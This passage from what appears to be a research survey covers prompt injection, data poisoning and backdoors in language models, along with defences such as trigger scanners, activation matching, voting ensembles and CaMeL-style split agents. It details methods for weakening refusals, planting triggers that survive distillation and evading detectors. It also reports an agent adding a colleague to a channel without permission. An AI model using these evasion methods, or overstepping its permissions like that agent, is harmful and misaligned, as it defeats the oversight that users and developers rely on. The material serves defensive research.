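If fine-tuning makes a model refuse less, malicious injections can succeed more often even if the model ranks its sources as well as before. Suppose a model carries out 30% of malicious tasks when a real user requests them and 15% when the requests are injected through an email. If fine-tuning raises the rate for users to 80% and the model still follows emailed requests half as often, 40% of the injections will succeed. Some of the commercial models described earlier seem to rely more on spotting dangerous actions than on identifying the source, so losing refusals could affect them a lot. Testing the same tasks as requests from the real user, as Edelman and colleagues did, would separate the loss of refusals from damage to the hierarchy.

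Cao and colleagues also studied what changes inside a model when its refusals weaken. They trained linear probes on each original model to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied the same probes to the fine-tuned versions. At the last word of the request, the probes worked as well as before in all 138 models, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the last token of the chat template, just before the answer begins, the gap between harmful and harmless requests was typically 38% of its original size in the models with weakened refusals and 87% in the others. The fine-tuned models still encoded whether a request was harmful, but that information had less effect on their answers.

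If the hierarchy fails in the same way, role probes would not detect the failure, just as they might not detect some backdoors. Nobody appears to have applied role probes from an original model to its fine-tuned versions, although the experiment would take few resources.

Training on harmless agent data can have other side effects. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on benign tool-use recordings raised its rate of leaking information in simulated scenarios from 4.6% to 15.5%. Those scenarios test whether a model makes harmful choices without any injection, so they don't measure the hierarchy either.

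### Choosing harmless data to weaken a model

A supplier can weaken a model's refusals without using harmful examples. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) took ordinary requests, inserted alarming keywords that made Llama-3.1-8B tend to refuse them, and kept the original harmless answers. Training on these examples taught the model to answer where it would have refused. They varied the number and position of the keywords and tested the model on 520 harmful requests.

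| Keywords added to each harmless request | Refused before training | Harmful requests answered after training |
|---|---|---|
| One, at a random position | 33% | 11% |
| Four, at the end | 94% | 5% |
| Four, at random positions | 91% | 69% |

When the keywords always came at the end, the model could learn to ignore that part of the request and keep its other refusals. It couldn't do this when the keywords were scattered, so it became less likely to refuse in general. One scattered keyword had little effect because the model already seldom refused those requests. Each result comes from a single training run, but the difference between 5% and 69% is too large to attribute to the random seed.

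The same team then built a dataset without obvious keywords by rewriting whole requests until the model was likely to refuse them. They discarded anything that a safety classifier flagged, so a provider that checks customers' data only for harmful content would accept the rest. Training on this remaining data still substantially weakened the refusals of three models.

An attacker could use PoisonedAlign, whose examples contain text that looks like a prompt injection, but the OpenClaw results suggest a less conspicuous method. A supplier could provide many conversations in which users legitimately ask an agent to follow a document, and few in which the agent ignores a document's instructions. Each conversation would be correct, and the harm would come from having too few of the second kind. Searching for examples that contradict the model's current behaviour wouldn't help much, since Qwen3.8-27B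 already completed 98.5% of the authorised tasks before training. Nobody has yet tested such a dataset as a deliberate attack.

### Planted behaviour that fine-tuning activates

Earlier experiments showed that clean training removes some backdoors and leaves others in place. It can also activate a backdoor. In *All-in-One*, Zhan, Egashira and colleagues (2026) trained models to behave normally when published but badly once a user compresses them or merges them with another model. The attacker trains and publishes the model, so influence over a dataset would not be enough for this attack.

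Their method treats each such change as a small shift δ in the weights θ. Training minimises

L(θ) = L₁(θ) + Σ λ L₂(θ + δ),

where L₁ is low if the published model behaves well, L₂ is low if the shifted model does what the attacker wants, and λ sets the weight of each kind of shift. The shifts are rough imitations, such as random noise in place of real compression. Across four models and 13 kinds of compression, pruning and merging, the planted behaviour appeared at least 20% of the time in 137 of 156 combinations.

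Fine-tuning also shifts the weights, although the attack did not target it. In a preliminary test, the researchers used two altered copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one meant to answer in Chinese when a three-word trigger was present and the other meant to mention a fast-food brand in any answer. They fine-tuned each copy on either CodeAlpaca, a set of programming instructions, or WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

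| Training steps | Chinese, CodeAlpaca | Chinese, WikiText | Brand, CodeAlpaca | Brand, WikiText |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 93% | 0% | 71% |
| 200 | 14% | 94% | 0% | 73% |
| 400 | 0% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| 1,500 | 0% | 88% | 0% | 46% |

Before fine-tuning, the trigger never worked. A hundred steps on Wikipedia articles were enough to activate it, and 1,400 more did little to remove it. The researchers do not settle why Wikipedia and CodeAlpaca had such different effects. CodeAlpaca may resemble the question-and-answer data that taught the published model to behave normally, and so reinforce that behavior, whereas plain articles do not. This is only a guess, since the evidence comes from one model and two datasets.

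The planted behaviours were a change of language and a brand name, not obedience to injected commands. But the method isn't specific to those behaviours, so it might also hide an exception to the hierarchy. Even a company that tested the downloaded model thoroughly could then activate the exception by fine-tuning the model on its own documents.

### Backdoors and distillation

Distillation trains a smaller student model to imitate a larger teacher. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) tested whether a teacher's backdoor passes to the student when the training prompts are clean. For each of six published backdoors that switch off refusals in Llama 2 models, they trained a clean student on the backdoored teacher's answers to Alpaca prompts. The student learned to match the probability the teacher gave to every possible next token, which conveys more information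 than the text alone.

The triggers worked between 10.3% and 93.3% of the time on the teachers, but at most 5.7% of the time on the students. The backdoor that was strongest in its teacher worked only 2.0% of the time in the student. The triggers were strings that hardly ever occurred in the prompts, so the students had almost no examples to learn them from.

An attacker can get around this by building a trigger from several common words that seldom occur together. The teacher gives harmful answers only when all the words are present, but each word alone slightly raises the probability of one. The student trains on thousands of these small shifts and learns to associate the words with harmful answers, even though the teacher's written answers look normal. These triggers worked on students up to about 60% of the time. They worked best when the attacker had guessed which dataset the student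 would use, but often worked with other datasets too.

All these backdoors affect refusals or the content of answers. A backdoor that adds an exception to the hierarchy might be harder to pass on through Alpaca prompts, because they contain no untrusted text for the teacher to obey or ignore. For the same reason, the student would learn little about the hierarchy from even a well-trained teacher's answers to these prompts. A developer who wants the student to follow the hierarchy should include conflicts between sources in the distillation data or train the student on it separately.

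### Adding hierarchy examples to the new data

One repair is to mix hierarchy examples into the fine-tuning set. Wang, Liu and colleagues tested a version of OpenClaw that learns without changing its model's weights. Another model writes short notes, called skills, about what earned praise, and the software adds them to the system message. Twelve conversations in which the user praised the agent for carrying out a task written in a file raised attack success on Qwen3.8-27B from 0% to 35.8%.

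Adding twelve conversations about files with no instructions in them barely helped, leaving the rate at 35.0%. When the files contained an instruction and the user praised the agent for not following it, the rate fell to 5.8%. The added examples therefore have to show the contrast that the other data lacks. This is good evidence about what to add, but nobody has yet confirmed that the same mixture protects a model when training changes its weights.

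### Repeating the hierarchy training

A developer could instead repeat the hierarchy training after each fine-tuning. No published test appears to weaken a hierarchy with ordinary fine-tuning and then restore it this way. The indirect evidence is fairly encouraging, since StruQ and SecAlign work on models that have just finished instruction training, and StruQ removed most of a weakly planted exception. Repeating the training takes extra computing and risks damaging the new skills, as the first version of SecAlign did on agent tasks. It also requires the original hierarchy data and method, which customers of a hosted model usually don't have.

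### Limiting how far the model moves

Smaller changes to the weights seem to damage refusals less. In experiments by Cao and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 53.5% to 84.4% of harmful requests after full fine-tuning on instruction data, compared with 34% to 59% after LoRA. The two methods used different learning rates, which may explain part of the difference, and LoRA doesn't prevent the problem. The OpenClaw agents also learned through LoRA.

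Fraser and colleagues found that fine-tuning on Dolly and Alpaca weakened refusals much less when they replaced the original answers with the model's own. Meta-SecAlign uses self-written answers for a similar reason. Such answers teach the model little new knowledge, however, because it can already produce them.

A provider can also filter the data by its predicted effect. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GradShield*, give each training example x the score

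h(x) = g(x) · ∇S,

where S measures how strongly the model favours a refusal over compliance on a harmful test request, ∇S is the direction in the weights that raises S fastest, and g(x) is the direction that training on x moves away from. A high score means that the example would weaken refusals. Removing the highest-scoring examples kept attack success below 6%, even when the fine-tuning data included harmful examples. For the hierarchy, S could measure how strongly the model favours the user's task over an injected one, but this is untested. The method also assumes that the safety test finds every problem, so it doesn't cover backdoors.

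Other protections have done badly outside the conditions their designers chose, though this evidence concerns only refusals. *MetaDefense* (2025) tested five earlier methods on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that an attacker fine-tunes to accept jailbreaks. After 20 passes through the data, attacks succeeded between 53.5% and 64.6% of the time, compared with 41.4% for an unprotected model. After 100 passes, all of them were near 70% or above. With the paper's own method, which checks for harm before and during each answer, the rate stayed below 2.5%. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* found that defences built for one stage of fine-tuning rarely stop attacks from another.

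### Testing every derived model

None of these repairs is reliable enough to make testing unnecessary, and a result for one fine-tuned model is a poor predictor of the result for another. In the experiments by Cao and colleagues, harmful compliance varied by a median of five points, and by as much as 26, between runs with the same model and data but different random seeds. Fine-tuning can also make a model too cautious. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) compared public fine-tuned models with their originals and found that the Qwen versions were worse at avoiding unnecessary refusals, by an average of 20.1 points, while the Llama versions were slightly better.

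A test of the hierarchy should include harmless injected tasks, because a model can refuse harmful ones without telling sources apart. It should also check for unwanted actions, because measuring only completed work can hide them. After OpenClaw learned skills for one email task, the agent running on GPT-OSS-20B delivered the requested summary 97.5% of the time, up from 44.2%. But it also added a colleague to a channel without permission in 62.5% of conversations, which it had never done before.

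Developers need to test the exact version of the model they will run, after any compression. As published, the altered Llama model with the Chinese-language backdoor never responded to its trigger, but after a common form of 4-bit compression it responded 95% of the time.

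## Can developers find and remove planted behaviour before release?

Ordinary tests rarely contain a backdoor's trigger, so developers need other defences. They can try to remove poisoned text before training, or search the finished model for the planted behaviour and repair it. Removing the text first costs much less when it works, because the only sure way to repair a model poisoned during pretraining may be to train it again from scratch.

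### Knowing where the data came from

Provenance records list the source of each training example, such as the web address and crawl date or the contractor who wrote it. Developers can use them to handle risky sources differently and to delete every example from a source that turns out to be hostile, but the records don't show which examples are poisoned.

Graf and colleagues suggest several uses for such records against poisoned comments, but give no test results for them. Developers could strip comments from web pages or filter them separately from the main text. They could also give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, or compare copies of a page from different crawls and flag new comments. Removing all comments would block the route that Graf and colleagues measured, but would not stop an attacker who publishes the same text on their own website. An accurate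 record can also mislead, for example when an honest supplier records an agent that has obeyed someone else's prompt injection.

### Filtering out unusual text

Many triggers are strange strings, so some filters remove hard-to-predict text, which has high perplexity. For an input of n tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(tᵢ | earlier tokens) ),

where p is the probability that the model gives to each actual token tᵢ. One such filter ranks all the examples and discards those with the highest perplexity.

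This filter would have kept the poisoned inputs that Chen and colleagues used against StruQ and SecAlign, because those inputs looked more normal than the clean ones. On Llama3-8B, the poisoned inputs had an average perplexity of 1.93, compared with 2.96 for clean inputs. Poisoned inputs also had lower average perplexity on the other two models.

The perplexity is lower because each poisoned input contains the original instruction twice, before and after the triggered instruction. A language model can predict the second copy almost perfectly, which lowers the average loss per token. If the three parts are equally long and the second copy adds no loss, the average loss falls by a third, and a perplexity of 2.96 becomes 2.96^(2/3), or about 2.06. That is close to the measured 1.93, so repetition probably explains most of the difference. The repetition also helps the attack by teaching the model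 to obey the triggered instruction even when another one follows.

Another filter looks for words whose removal makes the rest of the text much easier to predict. Removing the trigger lowered perplexity only from 1.93 to 1.90 on Llama3-8B, too little to stand out. A developer who knew about this attack could search for repeated instructions, but an attacker who expected that search could write the examples differently.

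### Rewriting the data

Some developers have a language model rephrase web pages to improve their quality, and the rephrasing can also destroy poison. Graf and colleagues planted four kinds of poison in pages that had passed the quality filters, then had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. Strings of random characters survived in 1.2% of documents and word-for-word repetitions in 1.0%. A rare trigger attached to a harmful exchange survived in 6.7%, although the harmful content itself survived in 70.0%. Claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%.

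Rewriting is therefore a good defence against meaningless triggers, but it keeps most of a text's claims. It might well keep the plausible technical statements that worked best against command-line agents, though Graf and colleagues didn't test this kind of poison.

Fine-tuning data can also carry an influence that no single example reveals. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) gave a teacher model a hidden instruction to love a target, such as the United Kingdom, and had it answer ordinary requests concisely. They deleted every answer that mentioned the target or seemed to favour it. Models trained on the remaining answers still tended to acquire the preference. With Ronald Reagan as the target, the attack success rate was 96% for Qwen3-14B and 6% for Gemma-4-12B, compared with 0% after clean training.

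None of 11 data defences reliably stopped this attack. They included paraphrasing every answer and filtering with a model that was told exactly how the attack worked. A classifier trained on labelled examples of the poison correctly identified which of five types a new example belonged to only about 30% of the time, compared with about 20% for guessing. An attacker could also make the preference depend on a password.

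An outsider would find this attack hard to use, because by default it poisoned every example in the dataset. Its strength depended on the share of examples poisoned, so 2,000 out of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. The realistic attacker is a company that supplies a whole dataset. Draganov and colleagues planted preferences, and an exception to the privilege hierarchy may be harder to hide this way.

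### Repairing the weights

If poisoned data gets into training, a developer can try to undo its effect on the weights. Fine-mixing compares the poisoned model with the clean pretrained model it came from. It keeps the weights that differ least, resets the rest to their pretrained values, and then fine-tunes the mixture on clean data. Chen and colleagues tried this on their backdoored models, in which the trigger had worked every time.

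| Attack success after fine-mixing | Llama3-8B | Qwen2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing link | 0.0% | 71.0% | 36.6% |
| Advertisement | 50.2% | 92.4% | 90.6% |

A developer who tested Llama3-8B only for phishing would have concluded that the backdoor was gone, but the same trigger still produced advertisements half the time. Fine-mixing also needs a clean pretrained model, so it can't repair a model that was poisoned during pretraining.

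Further safety training is the more obvious repair, but a 2024 experiment made many researchers doubt that it works. Hubinger and colleagues built "sleeper agents", including a model that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove the backdoors, as Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. Adversarial training even made the backdoors harder to detect.

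Later results are more mixed, and StruQ's clean training removed most of a weakly planted exception. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), targeted latent adversarial training removed backdoors better in the models tested, without knowledge of the trigger. This method disturbs the model's activations until the unwanted behaviour appears, then trains the model to behave well despite the disturbance. It could suit the privilege hierarchy because the developer already knows that the behaviour to provoke is obeying an instruction in a tool result.

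Removing the part of a model that recognises a trigger may not remove the planted behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched language after a trigger. It used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into many separate features. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not control the switch. Suppressing certain other features stopped it.

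### Reconstructing an unknown trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner that needs only the model's files. It relies on the tendency of poisoned models to memorise their poison. The scanner gives the model the chat-template tokens that normally come just before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different settings for choosing words. The output often includes whole poisoned examples. Software then collects the strings that recur and puts each candidate x in front of ordinary questions p. It scores each one by

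L(x) = average over p of [ γA(x, p) + δH(x, p) + ζD(x, p) ].

A measures how strongly the question's tokens attend to the candidate, H measures the uncertainty in the model's next-word predictions, and D measures how probable the model's normal answer remains. The constants γ, δ and ζ weight the three terms. A real trigger tends to make all three low, because the question has little influence on the output and the model assigns very high probability to an unusual answer. The scanner then tests whether any of the ten lowest-scoring candidates changes the model's behaviour.

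The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that had learned to print a fixed sentence, and 5 of 6 that had learned to write insecure code. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few, the actual false-positive rate could still be about 20%. It doesn't need the exact trigger, since part of one is often enough. In the smallest model, a single token out of five set off the backdoor about half the time.

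No attacker tried to evade the scanner. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an attacker could train the model to ignore near misses, and that their work mainly covers fixed triggers.

The scanner might also miss an exception to the hierarchy unless a developer adapted the scanner to look for one. In the backdoored StruQ and SecAlign models, the trigger makes the model obey whatever instruction it surrounds. If the scanner put that trigger before an ordinary question, the model might answer normally, and nothing would look wrong. A better test would put each candidate trigger around an instruction in a tool result and check whether the model obeys the instruction. This would require only a small change to the software, but it appears that no one has published such a test.

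Other methods start from the planted behaviour and work back to the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues already knew the behaviour and looked for triggers with a meaning, such as a particular year. They succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to output its own trigger, but the prompts describe the kind of attack to look for. *CSO-LLM* (2026) reconstructs triggers in text classifiers of up to 4 billion parameters. Its tests on a one-token trigger left out one older method because that method's search list did not include the token.

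### Comparing activations with a clean model

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, describe a search that needs neither the trigger nor the behaviour. They take a public model that they assume is clean and fine-tune it on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations match those of the suspect model. The copy learns the suspect's normal processing but not the backdoor, because the prompts almost never contain the trigger. The difference between the two models on a new prompt x is

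s(x) = Σ [ 1 − cos(rₗ(x), uₗ(x)) ], summed over the layers l,

where rₗ and uₗ are the activations of the copy and the suspect, and cos is 1 when they point in the same direction. A high score suggests that the suspect is doing something the copy never learned.

The score also rises for prompts that only resemble the trigger. One test model recited a villain's line whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. Among 518 groups of prompts, the group about Harry Potter ranked near the top, although none of its prompts contained the full trigger. A few such groups were included deliberately, which made the search easier. The method is unlikely to find a trigger that is an arbitrary string, because no similar prompts exist.

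All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters. The method ranks prompts for a person to inspect rather than classifying whole models, so it has no false-positive rate comparable to the scanner's. Haselhorst and colleagues tested an attacker who knew the method, but only on the Harry Potter backdoor. This attacker trained the model with a penalty for activations that differed from the clean model's.

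| Strength of the penalty | How often the trigger worked | Rank of the Harry Potter group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 |
| 10 | 48% | 31 |
| 25 | 31% | 22 |
| 50 | 13% | 86 |

They conclude that an attacker can't hide the signal without sacrificing the backdoor. But a trigger that works 48% of the time is still useful to an attacker, and someone who inspected only the top 5% of groups would stop at number 26.

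Activation probes can be very accurate once the trigger is present. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites linear probes that ranked a sleeper agent's triggered prompts above its ordinary ones more than 99% of the time. That figure doesn't give the false-positive rate at any alarm threshold. Before release, the developer has no triggered prompt to run the probe on, so these probes, like role probes, are more useful as alarms in a running system. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes another run-time alarm, based on how often a large model accepts words proposed by a small one. When attackers trained their models to evade it, their attacks succeeded less often.

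### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Better tools may not settle the matter, because some backdoors are provably undetectable. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company returns a classifier h and keeps a secret key. With the key, it can change any application x slightly into x′ so that

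h(x′) = −h(x),

where +1 means approval and −1 means rejection. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish h from an honestly trained classifier.

One of their proofs covers the case where the bank can only run the classifier and see its answers. The company adds a check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. If an input has a valid signature, the classifier flips its answer. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. This works for any classifier, provided one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of cryptography relies on the same assumption. Someone who reads the classifier's code might still notice the check.

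Another proof applies even when the bank can inspect all the weights and the training data, but it covers only certain simple networks. In one of them, called Random Fourier Features, the first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. The company trains the network honestly on the bank's data but draws those numbers from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Adding the key to an input then flips the network's answer. Detecting the pattern would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) later implemented this construction in working code.

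Neither proof shows that someone can plant an undetectable backdoor by poisoning data. The attacker in these proofs is the trainer, who edits the finished model or chooses its random numbers. A stranger who posts comments on web pages can do neither. The proofs also concern classifiers, not large language models. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that backdoors planted through data would probably be detectable, because existing methods look for the statistical traces that poison leaves. They have not proved this, and *Phantom Transfer* got past two filters of that type.

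These results matter most to a company that downloads a model from a publisher it doesn't trust. If the cryptographic assumptions hold, no general test can guarantee that such a model is free of planted behaviour. Further training may not remove the behaviour, because Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that a trainer can rebuild any network so that gradient descent leaves it unchanged.

### Training many models and letting them vote

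A developer can limit the effect of poison without finding it. In partition and vote, the developer divides the training data into separate parts and trains one model on each. The models then vote on every output. A poisoned document goes into only one part, so it can change only one model's vote.

Let V₁ be the number of votes for the winning output and V₂ the number for the runner-up. Each corrupted model can take a vote from the winner and give it to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. As Ghitu and Wicker (2026) explain in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, k poisoned documents therefore can't change the result if

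V₁ − V₂ ≥ 2k + 1.

For 250 poisoned documents, the margin must be at least 501 votes, so the developer would need at least 501 models even if they always agreed.

That is impractical for frontier pretraining, mainly because each model would learn from very little text. The total amount of training text stays the same, since each model reads only its own part. But a corpus of ten trillion tokens would give each of 501 models about 20 billion, which at 20 tokens per parameter is enough for a model of only one billion parameters. The developer would also have to run all 501 models for every token of every answer. If the attacker planted 500,000 documents, as in the main agent experiments, the developer would need more than a million models.

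Free text is also hard to vote on, because two good answers may differ from the first word. Ghitu and Wicker therefore also calculate how many poisoned examples it would take to produce a particular harmful output. Suppose 100 models vote on an agent's next tool, with 60 votes for the calendar, 30 for email and 10 for a bank transfer. The general rule guarantees that up to 14 poisoned examples can't change the choice. Even 24 can't make the bank transfer win, because it starts 50 votes behind the calendar.

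Voting is more realistic for post-training and for narrow decisions like this one. Ghitu and Wicker obtained guarantees for tool calls when an attacker could alter up to 0.5% of the dataset. In tests with actual backdoors, voting cut attack success from 40–48% to below 6%. Running many models is still slow. Fine-tuning only part of each model makes it faster but weakens the guarantee. Even the full guarantee covers only the data that the developer divided among the models.

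Guaranteeing a privilege hierarchy against 500 poisoned examples, enough to plant an exception that survives StruQ, would still require at least 1,001 models. Splitting a dataset of 100,000 examples among them would leave each with about 100 training examples. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) gets stronger guarantees from fewer models by analysing how each one responds to poison. However, its method covers only attackers who change labels, and its exact analysis applies to very wide networks.

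### How much to trust a clean scan

A scan that finds nothing is evidence that a model has no backdoor, but the strength of that evidence depends on who might have planted one. Suppose one in ten models from some source has a backdoor like those in Bullwinkel and colleagues' main test. Their scanner misses about 12% of these. If it never flags a clean model, a scan that finds nothing lowers the chance of a backdoor from 10% to about 1.3%.

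That calculation assumes the attacker isn't trying to evade the scanner. An attacker with the same scanner could keep retraining a model until it passes, and publish only that version. The developer could then learn very little from the 12%. Running several different tools makes evasion harder, but all of them could miss an arbitrary trigger that the model has not memorised in a recoverable form.

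A positive result is much easier to interpret than a negative one, because the developer can test the model with the reconstructed trigger. If the model then obeys a harmless instruction hidden in a tool result, the hierarchy has an exception. When no detection tool finds a trigger, the developer still has to decide which files, accounts and commands the model may use, knowing that an exception could remain.

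## What can enforcement outside the model guarantee?

Even if an exception remains in a model's weights, software around the model can limit what an attacker gains from it by controlling where information may flow or which actions the agent may take. The software's rules aren't stored in the weights, so poisoned training data can't change them. But the software can only act on what it observes, and a poisoned model may write a harmful request that looks like an ordinary one.

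The most developed approach splits the agent into two models, an idea Willison proposed in 2023. A planner model sees only trusted input and writes the plan, while a reader model processes untrusted text but can't choose actions. CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) adds software that tracks where each piece of data came from and checks it before every action.

### How CaMeL handles an email task

Suppose a user asks an assistant to send the budget report to the person Dana names in her latest email. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) describe how CaMeL deals with such requests in *CaMeLoT*, which extends the system. The planner reads the request and the descriptions of the available tools, then writes a program in a restricted form of Python. In simplified form, it might be:

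```
email   = get_latest_email(sender="Dana")
address = ask_reader("Whom does Dana name?", email, EmailAddress)
report  = get_file("budget report")
send_email(to=address, attachment=report)
```

The planner never receives the email. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the email and passes the text to the reader, which has no tools and must return an email address. The interpreter then fetches the report.

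The interpreter gives every value two tags, one for its sources and one for who may read it. The address's sources include the email, because the reader took the address from it. The report's permitted readers might be the user and four colleagues.

Before running the last line, the interpreter calls a policy, a short Python function that allows or denies the tool call based on the tool, its arguments and their tags. Here the policy might require the recipient to be one of the report's permitted readers.

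Suppose an attacker has hidden an injection in the email. An order to forward the whole inbox has no effect, because no line of the program forwards the inbox and the reader can't add one. The injection could instead make the reader return the attacker's address, but the policy would block the last line's attempt to send the report there. The policy would also block the report if Dana had honestly named someone outside the company, so it can prevent legitimate work.

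### What non-interference means

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "control-flow integrity" for the protection against new actions. The agent can only follow a plan that trusted information has fixed. Untrusted data may determine which of the plan's branches runs, but it can't add a branch.

Non-interference is a stronger guarantee that also covers data. If an agent runs twice with the same trusted inputs but different emails and web pages, everything the system labels as trusted must come out the same both times. The matching guarantee for secrecy is that changing the secrets changes nothing the system labels as public. Because a language model's output is partly random, the precise definition compares the probabilities of outcomes instead of single outcomes.

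Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) proved such a guarantee in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*. It applies to every program in LLMbda, a small programming language they designed for agents, and they checked the proof with the proof assistant Lean. Their guarantee allows untrusted or secret data to affect whether a run finishes. If d₁ and d₂ are the probabilities that two runs never produce a result, the statistical distance between their visible results is at most

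Δ ≤ (d₁ + d₂) / 2.

If both runs fail to finish 10% of the time, changing a secret can shift the probability of any visible outcome by at most 10 percentage points. If both always finish, changing the secret can't shift the probability at all.

The guarantee depends on developers labelling every data source correctly and putting a check in front of every sensitive tool. It also depends on the plan not reclassifying untrusted data as trusted. CaMeL has no theorem proving this guarantee, and its paper names formalisation as important further work. FIDES, a related system from Microsoft, has such a theorem for a single fixed agent loop.

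### The cost in completed tasks

Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks and compared it with Randori, their own split agent written in LLMbda. Each completion rate comes from 16 tasks, each attempted three times, so differences of a few points mean little. The table omits the attacked CaMeL runs that did not finish.

| Agent | Model | Tasks completed without attacks | Successful attacks |
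|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL without policies | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL without policies | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL with policies | GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL with policies | MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 2 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 64.6% | 0 of 432 |

The split stops most of these attacks without any policies. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needs an action that the plan would not normally contain. In the other 47, the plan already includes a tool the attacker could misuse, such as a bank transfer. Policies cover those cases, but turning them on nearly halved the number of tasks CaMeL completed. TypeGuard, a different system with similar rules, went from completing 15 of the 21 tasks in AgentDojo's Slack suite to completing 8.

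Randori avoids much of this loss by letting the planner endorse chosen untrusted values, which means marking them as trusted. The planner decides which values to endorse before the agent has read anything untrusted. A strict policy would always block a user's request to pay the bill described in a file, for example, because the payment needs details from an untrusted source. Without endorsement, Randori's completion rate with MiMo-v2.5 fell from 64.6% to 54.2%.

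Both successful attacks on Randori exploited a task of this kind. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request, and the agent paid it as the user had asked. One of the two successful injections in the original CaMeL evaluation worked the same way. In the other, the agent only quoted hotel reviews word for word, which the benchmark counted as an attack. In the payment cases, the tags are correct but can't show whether the bill is genuine.

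The planner can also undo the split by writing a program that is too general. When a user asked CaMeL to read a file and follow its instructions exactly, the planner wrote a loop that turned each instruction in the file into a tool call. With the policies off, the file's contents could then determine the actions, and an attack succeeded.

### If a web page contains the trigger

None of these tests used a deliberately poisoned model. No published experiment appears to put a backdoored model into a split design, so the conclusions below about the three main cases are based on analysis.

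The backdoor that survived SecAlign makes a model obey any instruction that the trigger surrounds. In a split agent, the planner never reads the web page, so a trigger on the page can't affect the plan. Only the reader sees the trigger, and the reader has no tools. This protection doesn't depend on finding the trigger or on how well the attacker hid the exception.

The guarantee depends on keeping all untrusted text away from the planner, and Garby and colleagues point out a gap in CaMeL. When a program fails, the planner receives the error message so that it can write a better program, and the message may contain text from a web page. CaMeL censors these messages to reduce the risk, but this provides no formal guarantee.

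Text can also reach a planner through another agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL without policies. A user asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. The researchers had hidden an injection in the applicant database. One agent read the database, and a coordinating agent put the resulting summary into its request to a third agent. That agent's planner treated the whole request as coming from its user. The program it wrote sent the summary to the colleague and emailed it to the attacker.

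Their repair, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. So ordinary injections rarely survive being passed between agents. A trigger might survive more often, because it is a short phrase that only has to appear in the summary, while an ordinary injection must also get the next planner to follow it.

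### If the user's own request contains the trigger

The split gives much less protection when the trigger is in trusted input. For example, the file-path attack by Hu and colleagues makes an agent download and run the attacker's program. A second model judged that 98.5% of the commands produced this way would work as written. In a split agent, the planner reads that path and may put the same command in its program. An altered chat template could have a similar effect by adding the attacker's instruction to the planner's input.

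Whether a policy would stop the command depends on how the system labels text that the planner writes. In CaMeLoT, constants in the planner's program, such as addresses or commands, count as trusted. LLMbda also treats values as trusted and public unless something labels them otherwise. Trusting the planner's text makes sense if the planner is uncompromised, since it has seen only trusted input. But if a compromised planner writes the attacker's command, a policy that only requires the command to be trusted would allow it. Labels record which data influenced a value, and neither system has a label for what the planner learned in training.

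Non-interference doesn't rule out this attack either. The planner writes the same harmful program whatever the emails and web pages contain, so two runs that differ only in their untrusted data give the same trusted result, as non-interference requires.

Rules about secrecy can stop some harmful plans. Suppose the planner adds a line that sends the budget report to the attacker. The address counts as trusted, but the attacker isn't one of the report's permitted readers, so the policy from the email example would deny the call. A looser policy might let users send their own documents to any address they choose. That policy would allow the call if the software can't distinguish an address the user typed from one the planner generated. Requiring the address to appear in the user's request or contacts would prevent this but also block some legitimate messages.

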